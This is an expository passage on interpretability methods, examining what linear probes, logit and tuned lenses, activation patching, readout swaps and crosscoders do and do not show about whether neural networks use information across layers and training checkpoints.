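A linear probe's accuracy can rise from one layer to the next while the amount of information about the input falls. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a linear probe has to decode whether they are equal. A straight line can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so the best accuracy is 75%. The next layer computes max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b). The sum of these new units is 2 if a and b are equal and 0 if they differ, so a linear probe now reaches 100%. But the new layer carries only 1.5 bits of information about the input, down from 2, because it no longer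 distinguishes a = 1, b = −1 from a = −1, b = 1.

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements also depend on how hard the information is to extract. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about parts of speech than the word alone does. But in Turkish, BERT's estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's, and it was higher in only five of eleven languages. They attribute the impossible results to limited training data, although they had chosen the best of 50 deep probes in each case. They recommend that future work measure ease of extraction, but do not propose a measure.

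*Conditional probing* (2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that probing is meaningless. It treats the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a variable, for example that a linear function can recover it. The researcher then measures how much information about the variable that kind of probe can extract from a representation beyond what it can extract from a baseline. In a depth profile, the baseline could be the input layer, and the gain would show what later layers have made accessible to the probe.

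A fall in probe accuracy across layers is harder to interpret than a rise because, as with any failed probe, the information may be gone or may still be present in a form the probe can't decode.

### Information from other token positions

The data-processing argument applies to all the activations in a layer together, but most probes of transformers use the vector at a single token position. Attention moves information between positions, so the information at one position can increase with depth.

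Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". Before the first layer, the vector for "love" depends only on the word and its place in the sentence. Even a perfect probe of that vector could not reliably identify the word's grammatical role. A later layer can add information from the neighbouring words, so a probe there can succeed.

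A rise in probe accuracy at one position can mean that information arrived from elsewhere or that the network made information already at that position easier to read. To tell which, researchers could train a strong probe on the same position at the earlier layer. If it succeeds, the information was already there. If it fails, they could train another probe on all positions of the earlier layer to check whether the network held the information somewhere else.

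### Why one probe can work at many layers

Instead of fitting a new probe at each layer, a researcher can train one probe and test it at the others, as in the temporal generalisation matrix. In a transformer, success in this test has a simple explanation that requires no layer to process the variable. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write Δ(ℓ) for the output that layer ℓ adds to the residual stream r(ℓ). If a linear probe has weights w, its score at a later layer m is

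w · r(m) = w · r(ℓ) + w · Δ(ℓ) + … + w · Δ(m−1).

The first term is the original score, so the score changes only if the layers in between add something along w. Suppose the noise along w at layer 5 has a standard deviation of 1 and the class means are 2 apart, so the probe is 84% accurate. If each of the next ten layers adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 along w, the total noise grows to √(1 + 10 × 0.09) = 1.38. The probe from layer 5 is still 77% accurate at layer 15, although none of those layers has read the variable or written anything about it.

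A probe should thus transfer between layers of a residual stream if no layer removes or drowns out the information it decodes. Transfer would be more surprising in a plain network without residual connections, where unit 7 of one layer has no built-in relation to unit 7 of the next. Applying the probe to each layer's Δ separately would show which layers write along the probe's direction, but finding which layers read from it requires an intervention.

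The logit lens is also a transfer test, but its decoder comes from the model itself. Saurez and colleagues credit it to the writer nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix W, the readout that normally gives each possible next token its score at the end. Apart from a rescaling step that most models apply before the readout, the final scores are

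W r(L) = W r(ℓ) + W Δ(ℓ) + … + W Δ(L−1).

The logit lens calculates the first term, which is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. A variable can be perfectly decodable without affecting this prediction. For instance, the vector at "boy" may encode that the noun is singular, while the logit lens at that position shows guesses about the next word.

The intermediate layers may also encode the coming prediction in a different form from the last layer. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) therefore fits a linear map and an offset for each layer before applying the readout. It trains these to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it measures how well a linear function of the layer predicts the model's output, whereas a probe predicts a label chosen by the researcher. Like a probe, the tuned lens can exploit any information that correlates with its target,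 so its success doesn't show that the later layers use the same information.

An experiment by Saurez and colleagues shows how much linear decodability depends on the readout. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear readout with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs, where the model arranged the numbers in a circle. In the other runs, the nonlinear readout got correct answers from activations that the linear probe mostly could not decode. A drop in linear probe accuracy at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the network isn't using the variable there.

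### Where a vision transformer uses its count

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with interventions in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. The network divides an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token. It also has a classification token, CLS, which starts as the same vector for every image and collects information through attention. Huang and Chang trained the network on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it counted them with 100% accuracy.

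They trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token at each layer. They intervened with activation patching, copying a token's activations from one image to the same layer and position in another. In the basic test, one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A.

| Layers | Object tokens: probe accuracy | Object tokens: effect of copying | CLS: probe accuracy | CLS: effect of copying |
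|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | low | changes the count if it adds or removes an object | low | no change |
| middle | rising, but below 90% | changes the count even if the same object is already there | above 90% | no change |
| final | above 90% | no change | above 90% | changes the count |

In the middle layers, copying object A's activations from the image with two objects into the image with one changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, and copying them in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. This is the most unexpected result, because A was in both images, so copying its activations did not add or remove an object. A's tokens must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the image, which later layers used.

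Further tests suggest that this information was incomplete. In one test, Huang and Chang used an image with four objects and a version showing only its rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activations from the first image into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8, counting from 0, but had no effect at layers 9 to 11. Copying one square's activations as well raised the answer to 3 at layers 6 and 7. No combination they tried restored the answer to 4. They report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images.

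The study calls the middle-layer object tokens weakly decodable but causally strong. Part of this contrast may arise because the probe had to identify the exact count from ten options, while the basic intervention only had to move the answer between 1 and 2. A rough signal for "more objects" could be enough for the intervention but not for the probe. The probes may also have had too little data, since training on three quarters of the 1,000 images gives about 750 examples of each kind of token, and each token is a vector of 768 numbers. A probe trained on more images to distinguish only one object from two would have made a fairer comparison.

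The architecture explains why the object tokens have no effect after layer 11, the last layer. In a standard vision transformer, the final classifier reads only the CLS vector, and object tokens can influence that vector only through attention in a later layer. Copying also had no effect at layers 9 and 10, but this is a finding about the trained network and not a consequence of the design, because later attention could still have carried the tokens' contents to CLS.

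The count can still become decodable from the object tokens because attention runs in every direction. These tokens receive information from one another and from CLS, and nothing in training penalises extra copies of the count. The background tokens also carried a highly decodable count in the final layers. Similarly, in a language model, the last layer's activations at earlier tokens cannot affect the prediction of the word after the final token, but a probe may still do very well on them.

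In the middle layers, replacing the CLS vector did not change the answer, even though the count was already more than 90% decodable and a path to the output remained. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still writing new information from the object tokens into CLS. If so, the object tokens would have restored the original image's count after the replacement. The network might still use the count in CLS when it agrees with the object tokens. To test this, the researchers would have to change CLS and the object tokens together.

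### Decodable at sixteen layers, most effective at one

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, made a similar comparison in Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model trained on text and images. They computed the direction between the average vectors for text and image tokens, then removed the activity along this direction while the model answered questions without images. In the navigation task, the model says whether a list of movements leads back to the start. In the control task, it says whether a logical expression is true or false.

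A linear probe given the full activation vector identified each prompt's task with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. The researchers attribute this to the tasks' different vocabularies, since only one task mentions left and right. Because accuracy was the same at every layer, this result does not help locate anything in the network. A second probe received only one number, the activation's position along the chosen direction.

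| Layers | Mean accuracy of the one-number probe | Change in navigation accuracy after removal at a single layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 94% | at most −6.0 points at layers 0–4, −27.6 at layer 5, −20.8 at layer 6 |
| 7–15 | 98% | −21.2 points at layer 7 |
| 16–31 | 68% | +0.8 points at layer 20, in a separate run |

Removal at layer 5 had the largest effect, raising accuracy on the logical expressions by 5.6 points. The probe's accuracy was also perfect at layer 5, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that decodability and causal effect coincide there. The evidence for this is weak. The probe did almost as well throughout layers 0 to 15, so its accuracy could not have singled out layer 5. That accuracy was also at most 1.45 standard deviations above the average for randomly chosen directions. Finally, the probe identified the task, whereas the intervention was meant to reveal how the model represents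 space.

The size of the causal effect is also uncertain. In the separate run that included layer 20, removal at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by only 13.2 points. In the main run, accuracy fell by 27.6 points, from 42.0% to 14.4%, on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. Many replies probably contained no usable answer even before the intervention, and an increase in such replies may explain some of the drop.

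To find out whether the models encode the path itself, Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on navigation prompts alone. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, a full probe predicted whether the path ended ahead of or behind the start with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. In eight other models, this probe worked best at layer 0. Such an early peak does not mean that the model has already followed the path, because a probe could get many of these answers right from how often words such as "forward" and "backward" appear.

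BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, showed a different mismatch. It has a separate pathway for each function, and the researchers computed a direction for each pathway. The one-number probe on the interpretation pathway's direction reached 73% accuracy at layer 27, 2.65 standard deviations above random directions. Removing that direction from layers 21 to 27 did not harm performance on spatial tasks more than on control tasks. Removing 16 directions at once lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on the spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on the controls. Removing these directions clearly impairs the model, but the test gives no reason to think that they serve spatial reasoning in particular.

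In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with a strong causal effect at layer 8 identified the task with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that decodability and causal importance can differ. But a direction can matter for spatial reasoning without distinguishing navigation prompts from logical expressions, for example if its values are similar for both but later layers use it only for navigation. A more direct test would have compared the direction's causal effect with how well the spatial information itself could be decoded.

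### Uses of a depth profile

A depth profile can show that information has reached a particular place in the network. In the counting network, CLS starts out identical for every image, so decoding the count from it in the middle layers shows that attention has delivered the information by then. With comparable probes and suitable controls, researchers can also make what Belinkov calls relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Such comparisons are enough to choose a layer for a separate classifier built on the activations.

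Profiles have also guided model design. Belinkov describes work in which probes, along with other methods, suggested that the lower layers of language models deal with local patterns and the higher layers with global ones. Researchers then built a question-answering model that processes the question and the passage separately in its lower layers and together in its higher layers.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using a sweep of probes to decide where to try interventions first, since interventions take more compute. In Chameleon-7B, this would have narrowed the search from 32 layers to 16 and kept the layer where intervening was most effective. In the counting network, it would have favored the object tokens in the final layer, which have no effect, over the middle-layer tokens that do have an effect. A sweep can therefore help order the interventions, but a low probe score is not a good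 reason to skip a layer.

An unexpected profile can also reveal a fault in training. Alain and Bengio built a network with 128 layers to classify handwritten digits and added a connection that let the signal bypass the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed no useful signal passing through the bypassed layers. The network's overall error did not reveal this. Removing those layers and measuring the error again would directly test whether the network needed them.

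## What probing training checkpoints shows

A depth profile compares the layers of one trained network, but researchers can also compare the same layer across checkpoints saved during training. If they train a new probe at each checkpoint, they can see when a variable becomes decodable. They can also check whether the code stays the same by training a probe at one checkpoint and testing it at others without refitting. Most studies of training refit the probe, and many conclude from the resulting curve that a network first forms an internal representation and later comes to rely on it.

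### A new probe at every checkpoint

In *Probing Across Time*, an early large study of this kind, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a language model that fills in masked words, for one million steps and probed about 62 checkpoints. Linear probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech achieved 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and it hardly learned many of the reasoning tasks. The tests of facts, common sense and reasoning used the model's own predictions instead of trained probes, so the comparison mixes decodability with behaviour.

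Like the diagonal of the temporal generalisation matrix, a curve of refitted probes does not show whether the code stayed the same.

### One probe carried to other checkpoints

A probe trained at one checkpoint and tested on a later one can detect a change in how a layer encodes information, but it can also fail when the network's computation hasn't changed. Suppose a layer outputs the vector a and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. If training rotates every activation vector from a to aR and changes the weights to RᵀW, the product is still aW, because RRᵀ is the identity. The network's output is the same as before, but a probe trained on the old activations may now perform at chance.

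Orthogonal Procrustes alignment corrects for this kind of change. The researcher runs the same inputs through both checkpoints, subtracts the mean, and stores the activations as the rows of two matrices, A for the old checkpoint and B for the new one. The aim is to find the rotation (or reflection) R that makes AR as close as possible to B, measured by the sum of squared differences. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation:

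AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, and R = UVᵀ.

The researcher then applies the old probe to BRᵀ, which is the new activity expressed in the old coordinates.

A small example shows what alignment can distinguish. As before, the class means are two standard deviations apart, so a new probe is 84% accurate. The variation that acts as noise for the probe is the same at both checkpoints, apart from any rotation.

| Change between checkpoints | Old probe | Old probe after alignment | New probe |
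|---|---|---|---|
| all activity rotates by 90 degrees | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| only this variable moves to a perpendicular direction | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| the variable disappears | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Alignment fully restores the probe's performance only when the variable and the rest of the activity moved together. In the middle row, the variable moved but the rest of the activity did not, so the best overall rotation is a compromise between tracking the variable and leaving everything else in place.

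The right score depends on the claim being tested. The score without alignment shows whether an unchanged later part of the network could still read the variable. The aligned score shows whether the variable kept its position relative to everything else in the representation. The aligned score also needs held-out data, because a rotation in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million adjustable parameters. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so with few examples some rotation will map almost any set of vectors onto any other set of similar lengths.

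### Subject number in Pythia

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares what a linear probe can decode during training with what the model's output expresses. It uses Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout their 143,000 training steps. In the simplest task, the model reads a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" and should give "are" a higher score than "is". The 320 prompts combine 20 nouns, in the singular and plural, with eight phrases. The researchers probe the last hidden state for whether the subject is singular or plural, and no noun appears in both the probe's training and test data.

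In Pythia-6.9B, a logistic probe was close to perfect by step 512, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was at chance. The table gives results for a second type of linear probe on this task and two others.

| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| agreement with various verbs | 43% | 95% | 49% | 100% | 90% |
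| choice of pronoun such as "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 85% | 90% |

Probes given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance on the first task, so the wording does not explain the result. But the probe led the output at only one checkpoint, because the output had already improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested. In the pronoun task, probe and output accuracy rose over the same period, with little or no lead for the probe.

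Such studies need an untrained baseline because a probe can be accurate before the model has learned anything. In another task, where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object, a probe was already 92% accurate at step 0. For comparing two numbers, the probe started at 86% and reached 100% by the end of training, when the model's output was only 63% accurate. He and colleagues point out that a probe can learn a value for each number from the identity of its token, so its success doesn't show that the model has compared the two numbers but fails to express the result.

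### Swapping the readout

At step 512, the readout of Pythia-6.9B had itself hardly been trained. The delay in the output might therefore come from the readout, from the hidden states that it reads, or from both. Let h be the last hidden state and w the readout's weights for "are" minus its weights for "is". The model prefers "are" when h · w is positive. Between two checkpoints, this score changes by

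Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

The three terms are the change in the hidden state, the change in the readout, and a part that requires both changes. A *readout swap* isolates the change in the readout by applying one checkpoint's readout to another checkpoint's hidden state. Like the logit lens, it uses the model's own readout as the decoder.

A three-unit example shows what a swap can reveal. Let h be (1, 0, 0) after a plural subject and (−1, 0, 0) after a singular one, and let w be (0, 1, 0). A probe can decode the subject's number perfectly, but h · w is always zero. The model could learn to answer correctly in three ways:

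- The readout changes to (1, 0, 0). The new readout then also works on the old hidden states.
- The hidden states move to (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The readout has not changed, so a swap does nothing for the old states.
- The hidden states gain a third component, becoming (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), and the readout becomes (0, 1, 1). The new readout fails on the old states, although it had to change.

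On the "is" or "are" task, He and colleagues applied the readouts from all the other intermediate checkpoints to Pythia-6.9B's hidden states at step 512, and even the best readout performed at chance. A slow readout alone is therefore unlikely to explain this gap, and the hidden states probably had to change too.

Swapping in the final checkpoint's readout did help later in training. In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the model's own readout chose the right verb for 80.0% of the prompts, and the final readout chose it for 92.5% from the same hidden states. The researchers then aligned the final readout with the step-1,000 readout by orthogonal Procrustes, fitting the alignment to the rows of the two readout matrices instead of to activations, and accuracy fell to 56.6%. Matching only the overall scale of the two matrices left accuracy at 92.5%.

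He and colleagues conclude that the improvement depends on the final readout's coordinate frame. If the final readout had only learned better relations between words while its coordinates drifted, alignment should have preserved the gain. But the aligned readout is also much worse than the original 80.0%, so the rotation itself did damage. One possible reason is that the weights for "is" and "are" had moved towards the direction that encodes grammatical number in the hidden states, and a rotation fitted to the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens undid this. The experiment cannot separate that useful change from arbitrary coordinate drift.

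There is better evidence for a slow readout in next-word prediction generally. Replacing Pythia-1B's readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the average loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and 0.15 for those from step 512. (A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms.) Later readouts were still better after alignment. However, only 2.3% of the predictions in this test were for English text, though Pythia trained mostly on English. For English, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512.

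### Changing only the readout's learning rate

He and colleagues also intervened on training. They trained models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights on the same 10 billion tokens, and multiplied the learning rate of the readout alone by 0.25, 1 or 4. Here the probe predicted which of four frequency classes, from common to rare, the next token would belong to, and the researchers compared the probe's prediction with the class of the token the model predicted.

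The probe's early lead over the output was larger when the readout learned more slowly. The lead had disappeared by step 1,024 at the two higher learning rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. In the slowest run, replacing the step 256 readout with the one from step 512 also lowered the loss on step 256 hidden states by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after alignment. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's hidden states gave the lowest loss with that checkpoint's own readout. The runs' final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so the learning rate affected the timing far more than the final loss.

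This is causal evidence that how fast the readout learns can affect when a behaviour appears. The experiment used one training run per setting, in models where the readout holds about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The faster readout also changed the hidden states, because the two train together. The experiment measured a coarse property of the next token, so it does not establish what delayed subject–verb agreement in the larger models.

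### Why the earlier event need not be the cause

A probe's lead over the output is partly built into the comparison. When a model chooses between "is" and "are", its readout is a linear classifier that uses the sign of h · w, where h is the hidden state and w is a weight vector. A linear probe could learn the same weights, so the best possible linear probe is at least as accurate as the output on the same hidden states. With enough data, the variable must therefore become decodable before the behaviour appears or at the same time, whether or not the model later relies on it. Finding that the probe leads is thus uninformative, though the size and duration of its lead are informative.

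The two-unit network from the first section shows how the inference can go wrong. Suppose unit h2 begins to carry the variable at step 500 and unit h1 at step 1,000, and the output depends only on h1. A probe on both units succeeds from step 500, and the behaviour appears at step 1,000. Deleting h2 at any point would not change the behaviour, even though the order suggests that the early representation made it possible.

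A measure based on gradients comes closer to testing use. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 properties at 19 Pythia checkpoints. They then computed the gradient of the next-word loss with respect to the activations, which shows how a small change in each direction would affect the loss. If a probe's weights span k of the layer's d dimensions, and a fraction π of the squared gradient lies within them, their measure is

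log₂ (π / (k/d)).

A value of 1 means these directions hold twice the share expected for random ones. Concept Energy is the measured value minus the value for a probe trained on random word labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

Concept Energy's first clear peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. So the loss was often already sensitive to a probe's directions before the property became much easier to decode. A large gradient shows that changing the activity along those directions would affect some prediction, but not that the prediction would change in the way expected for that property. Wang and colleagues also found that Concept Energy often falls, or peaks again, while the probe's score stays high, so the score alone would not reveal these changes in sensitivity.

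### Steering at 48 checkpoints

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether models use the information that probes decode by intervening at every checkpoint. The study covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four types of task. For each combination, Xun trained a probe on the residual stream and then steered the model by adding the probe's direction, scaled to length one, at the probed site. Xun measured how much this changed the answer's score relative to its strongest competitor and compared the change with the effect of random directions of the same length.

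The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 on the development data at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The output took much longer to separate the answers. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output's AUROC rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training. Steering was indistinguishable from random edits in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It reduced the answer's score in four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, and raised it in one. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal, and that this gap remains in larger models.

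The results do not show that the models ignored the information. By the end of training, the output of the 2.8-billion-parameter model separated the answers with an AUROC of 0.968, so information about the answer must have reached the output, even though steering had no detectable effect at that checkpoint. The information may have travelled through other directions or sites, which an edit along one direction at one site would miss. Marks and Tegmark's comparison of truth probes had already shown that two directions can classify equally well but differ about sixfold in their causal effect.

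The edit may also have been too small. No edit of length one changed the answer's score by more than 0.016 anywhere in the study. Xun uses the typical effect of a random edit as the noise floor, which was 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 in the largest model, so even a change of 0.016 would have been below the noise floor in both. Xun replies that stronger edits also had no effect, but this answers the objection only if the strongest edits were large enough to move the output at all. A positive control, such as copying in the whole activation vector from an input with the opposite answer, would settle this.

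The size of a fixed-length edit relative to normal activity also changes across checkpoints. Xun measured headroom, the typical size of the activity along the probe's direction, and found that in the largest model it grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. An edit of length one was therefore about 26 times the usual activity at first and less than half of it by the end. Xun takes this growth as evidence that the model represents the variable more and more strongly while the readout uses it less and less. But headroom includes all activity along the direction, whether or not it varies with the answer, so it could grow just because activations grew overall.

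Another problem with the claimed order is that the study has no checkpoint before step 1,000. The probes were already almost perfect at that checkpoint, so the study could not have observed anything developing earlier. Without a probe at step 0, we cannot tell whether the models had learned the variable by step 1,000 or the probes were detecting it from the wording of the prompts. Such a cue is more likely because the tasks are narrow contrasts between answer formats. Xun preregistered two hypotheses, about how the onset of control would shift with model size and with training, and reports that the results were inconclusive for both.

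A replication on OLMo-2, another family of models with public checkpoints, produced smaller effects in the same direction. It covered only two model sizes, and Xun rates it as weak under rules fixed in advance.

By computing a digital fingerprint of each file, Xun also found that some widely copied files for Pythia-2.8B were labeled as different training steps but contained identical weights. According to a report Xun cites, this affected steps 0 to 6,300. Xun used a verified version instead. Anyone who probed the faulty files would have found a flat learning curve and perfect transfer between checkpoints, and might have mistaken both for signs of a stable representation.

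### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A probe, refitted or carried, can only follow a variable that the researcher has chosen. Checkpoint crosscoders look for features without labels. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. For a given input, every checkpoint uses the same underlying coefficients z, but each has its own directions D:

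reconstruction at checkpoint t = z₁D₁(t) + z₂D₂(t) + …

Feature 7 at one checkpoint therefore corresponds to feature 7 at the next, even if the coordinates have changed. The length of its direction vector at each checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature contributes there.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of language-model checkpoints. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. They used an attribution score to compare each feature's importance across checkpoints. For a feature that detects the word fragment "ans", as in "vans", the scores at three successive checkpoints were 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. Simple detectors like this one faded, while features for grammar emerged and were stronger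 by the time the model had trained on 286 billion tokens. Ge and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method, and He and colleagues adapted its design to build a crosscoder for the readout's weights.

A feature is shared if the same inputs activate it at different checkpoints. The crosscoder can give that feature a different direction at each checkpoint, so a probe trained at one checkpoint may still fail at another. The results also depend on which checkpoints go into the dictionary. When He and colleagues fitted a dictionary to all their Pythia-1B checkpoints, 24% of the features were strong early and then decayed. When they fitted a new one without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

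He et al. also intervened on crosscoder features. They selected eight that supported the right verb in Pythia-1B and removed their directions from the hidden states at step 1,000. This removed at most 1% of the hidden state's length, but the accuracy of the model's own readout fell from 78.1% to 50.0%. The model was evidently using activity in those directions by step 1,000, but the result does not show whether it needed them earlier to learn agreement.

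### Suppressing a structure during training

Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on an earlier internal structure by preventing that structure from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. This structure appears abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improves sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

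Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L(masked words) + λ Σ γ(i, j).

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words i and j, and γ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

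| Training | Loss on masked words | GLUE | BLiMP (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| structure rewarded | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure prevented the sudden improvement in grammar and left the BLiMP score at 0.67 instead of 0.74. This is much better evidence that grammar depends on the structure than the order of events in an ordinary run. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, although they add that the model eventually represents some of it in other ways. A score of 0.67 is well above chance, so the model learned a good deal of grammar without the structure. Rewarding the structure did not raise the score, and across ordinary runs with different random seeds, models with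 more of it were no better at grammar.

The penalty also raised the loss and lowered the GLUE score, so some of the drop on BLiMP may reflect a generally worse model. It discouraged every attention head from attending to the words that matter most for grammar. A model that cannot attend from a verb to its subject will often get their agreement wrong, whatever it has learned. Penalising attention between the same number of unrelated words would help separate these effects from the loss of the structure itself.

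Removing the structure from a finished model would not show whether the network needed it for learning. Chen and colleagues warn that a network may fail after such a removal because other parts have adapted to a component that, like a vestigial organ, no longer does anything useful. A structure might also be essential for learning a skill but idle once the network has learned it. To distinguish a structure that the network needed for learning from one that the trained network still uses, researchers could suppress it only during the period when it normally forms and, in a separate experiment, remove it only after training.

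## Whether a decoder that predicts behaviour shows use

Interventions take compute in artificial networks and are often impossible in human brains, so researchers look for easier ways to tell whether a system uses decoded information. One way is to test whether the decoder's output tracks the system's behaviour from example to example. Researchers can compare the decoder's accuracy on examples the system gets right and wrong, or check whether the system responds faster or more confidently to examples far from the decoder's boundary. Both tests measure a correlation with behaviour, and a signal that the system never uses can produce the same correlation.

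### Decoding when the system makes a mistake

In the error-split test, the researcher trains a decoder for a variable that matters to the task, divides the held-out examples by whether the system responded correctly, and scores the decoder on each group. If the response depends on the decoded signal, a weak or wrong signal should cause errors, so the decoder should do worse on the examples the system got wrong.

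Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) applied this test to brain scans of people telling shapes apart. As Ritchie and colleagues describe the study, decoders could read the shape's category from the retinotopic cortex, where neighbouring points respond to neighbouring points in the image, whether or not people answered correctly. They could read it from the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a later visual area, only when people answered correctly. This suggests that only the patterns in the LOC guided the response.

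Accuracy can fall on error trials because the signal is weak or because it carries the wrong category. A stricter test is therefore whether the decoder makes the same mistake as the person. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) describes the LOC result as a match of this kind, but the main text of the original article does not report one. A later experiment by Woolgar and colleagues (2019) did find such a match. According to *Does decoding the brain tell us about the mind* (MRC CBU, 2021), a summary from the Cambridge laboratory involved, activity in frontal and parietal regions predicted what sort of error a person would make, while activity elsewhere did not. Matching errors are better evidence of use than a drop in accuracy, because random noise would not make one wrong answer more likely than another.

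But even if a decoder's errors match the network's, the network may not use the information the decoder reads. In the two-unit network from the first section, h1 and h2 both carry the variable z, and the output is the sign of h1. The table gives the accuracy of a decoder that reads only the unused unit, h2, in three versions of this network.

| Source of the network's errors | Accuracy of h2 when the output is right | Accuracy of h2 when the output is wrong |
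|---|---|---|
| independent noise in each unit | 98% | 98% |
| the same noise, but half the inputs give both units a signal only a quarter as strong | 86% | 71% |
| an earlier layer misreads 10% of inputs, and both units copy its answer | 100% | 0% |

In the first version, the test correctly gives no sign that the network uses h2. In the second, hard inputs weaken h2 and also cause most of the output errors, so h2 is less accurate when the output is wrong. In the third, h2 repeats all of the network's mistakes, but deleting it would not change the output.

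Comparing right and wrong outputs among equally hard inputs solves the problem in the second version, because h2 is 69% accurate in both groups when the signal is weak. It does not help in the third version, where both units receive the same error.

The test can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose the correct output depends on two variables, and the network reads the first correctly but gets the second wrong. The first variable can still be decoded perfectly when the output is wrong, even though the network used it every time.

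### What a Basque language network still encoded

In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) ran an early version of the error-split test on an artificial network. In Basque, a suffix on a noun phrase marks the phrase's number and its case, which indicates its role in the sentence. They removed these suffixes and trained a bidirectional LSTM to restore them. The verb still showed the number and role of each noun phrase, so the network could infer the suffix if it connected each phrase to the right verb.

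They then probed the network's hidden state at each word for number, for case, and for whether the closest verb was grammatically connected to the word. The last two rows of the table are for sentences containing the verb *da* ("is").

| Variable | Probe | Network chose the right suffix | Network chose the wrong suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| number | two hidden layers | 95.0% | 74.7% |
| case | two hidden layers | 93.5% | 69.7% |
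| connection to closest verb | linear | 70.2% | 56.2% |
| connection to closest verb | one hidden layer | 75.6% | 69.3% |

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the hidden state largely contains the information needed for the right suffix even when the network predicts the wrong one. The 74.7% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Always guessing the more common number would be right for 67.3% of the words with correct suffixes, and the paper does not give the corresponding baseline for the errors. A wrong suffix can also have the right number. If the network predicts *-ak*, which can mark an absolutive plural, instead of the ergative plural *-ek*, it may have used the number correctly and got only the case wrong.

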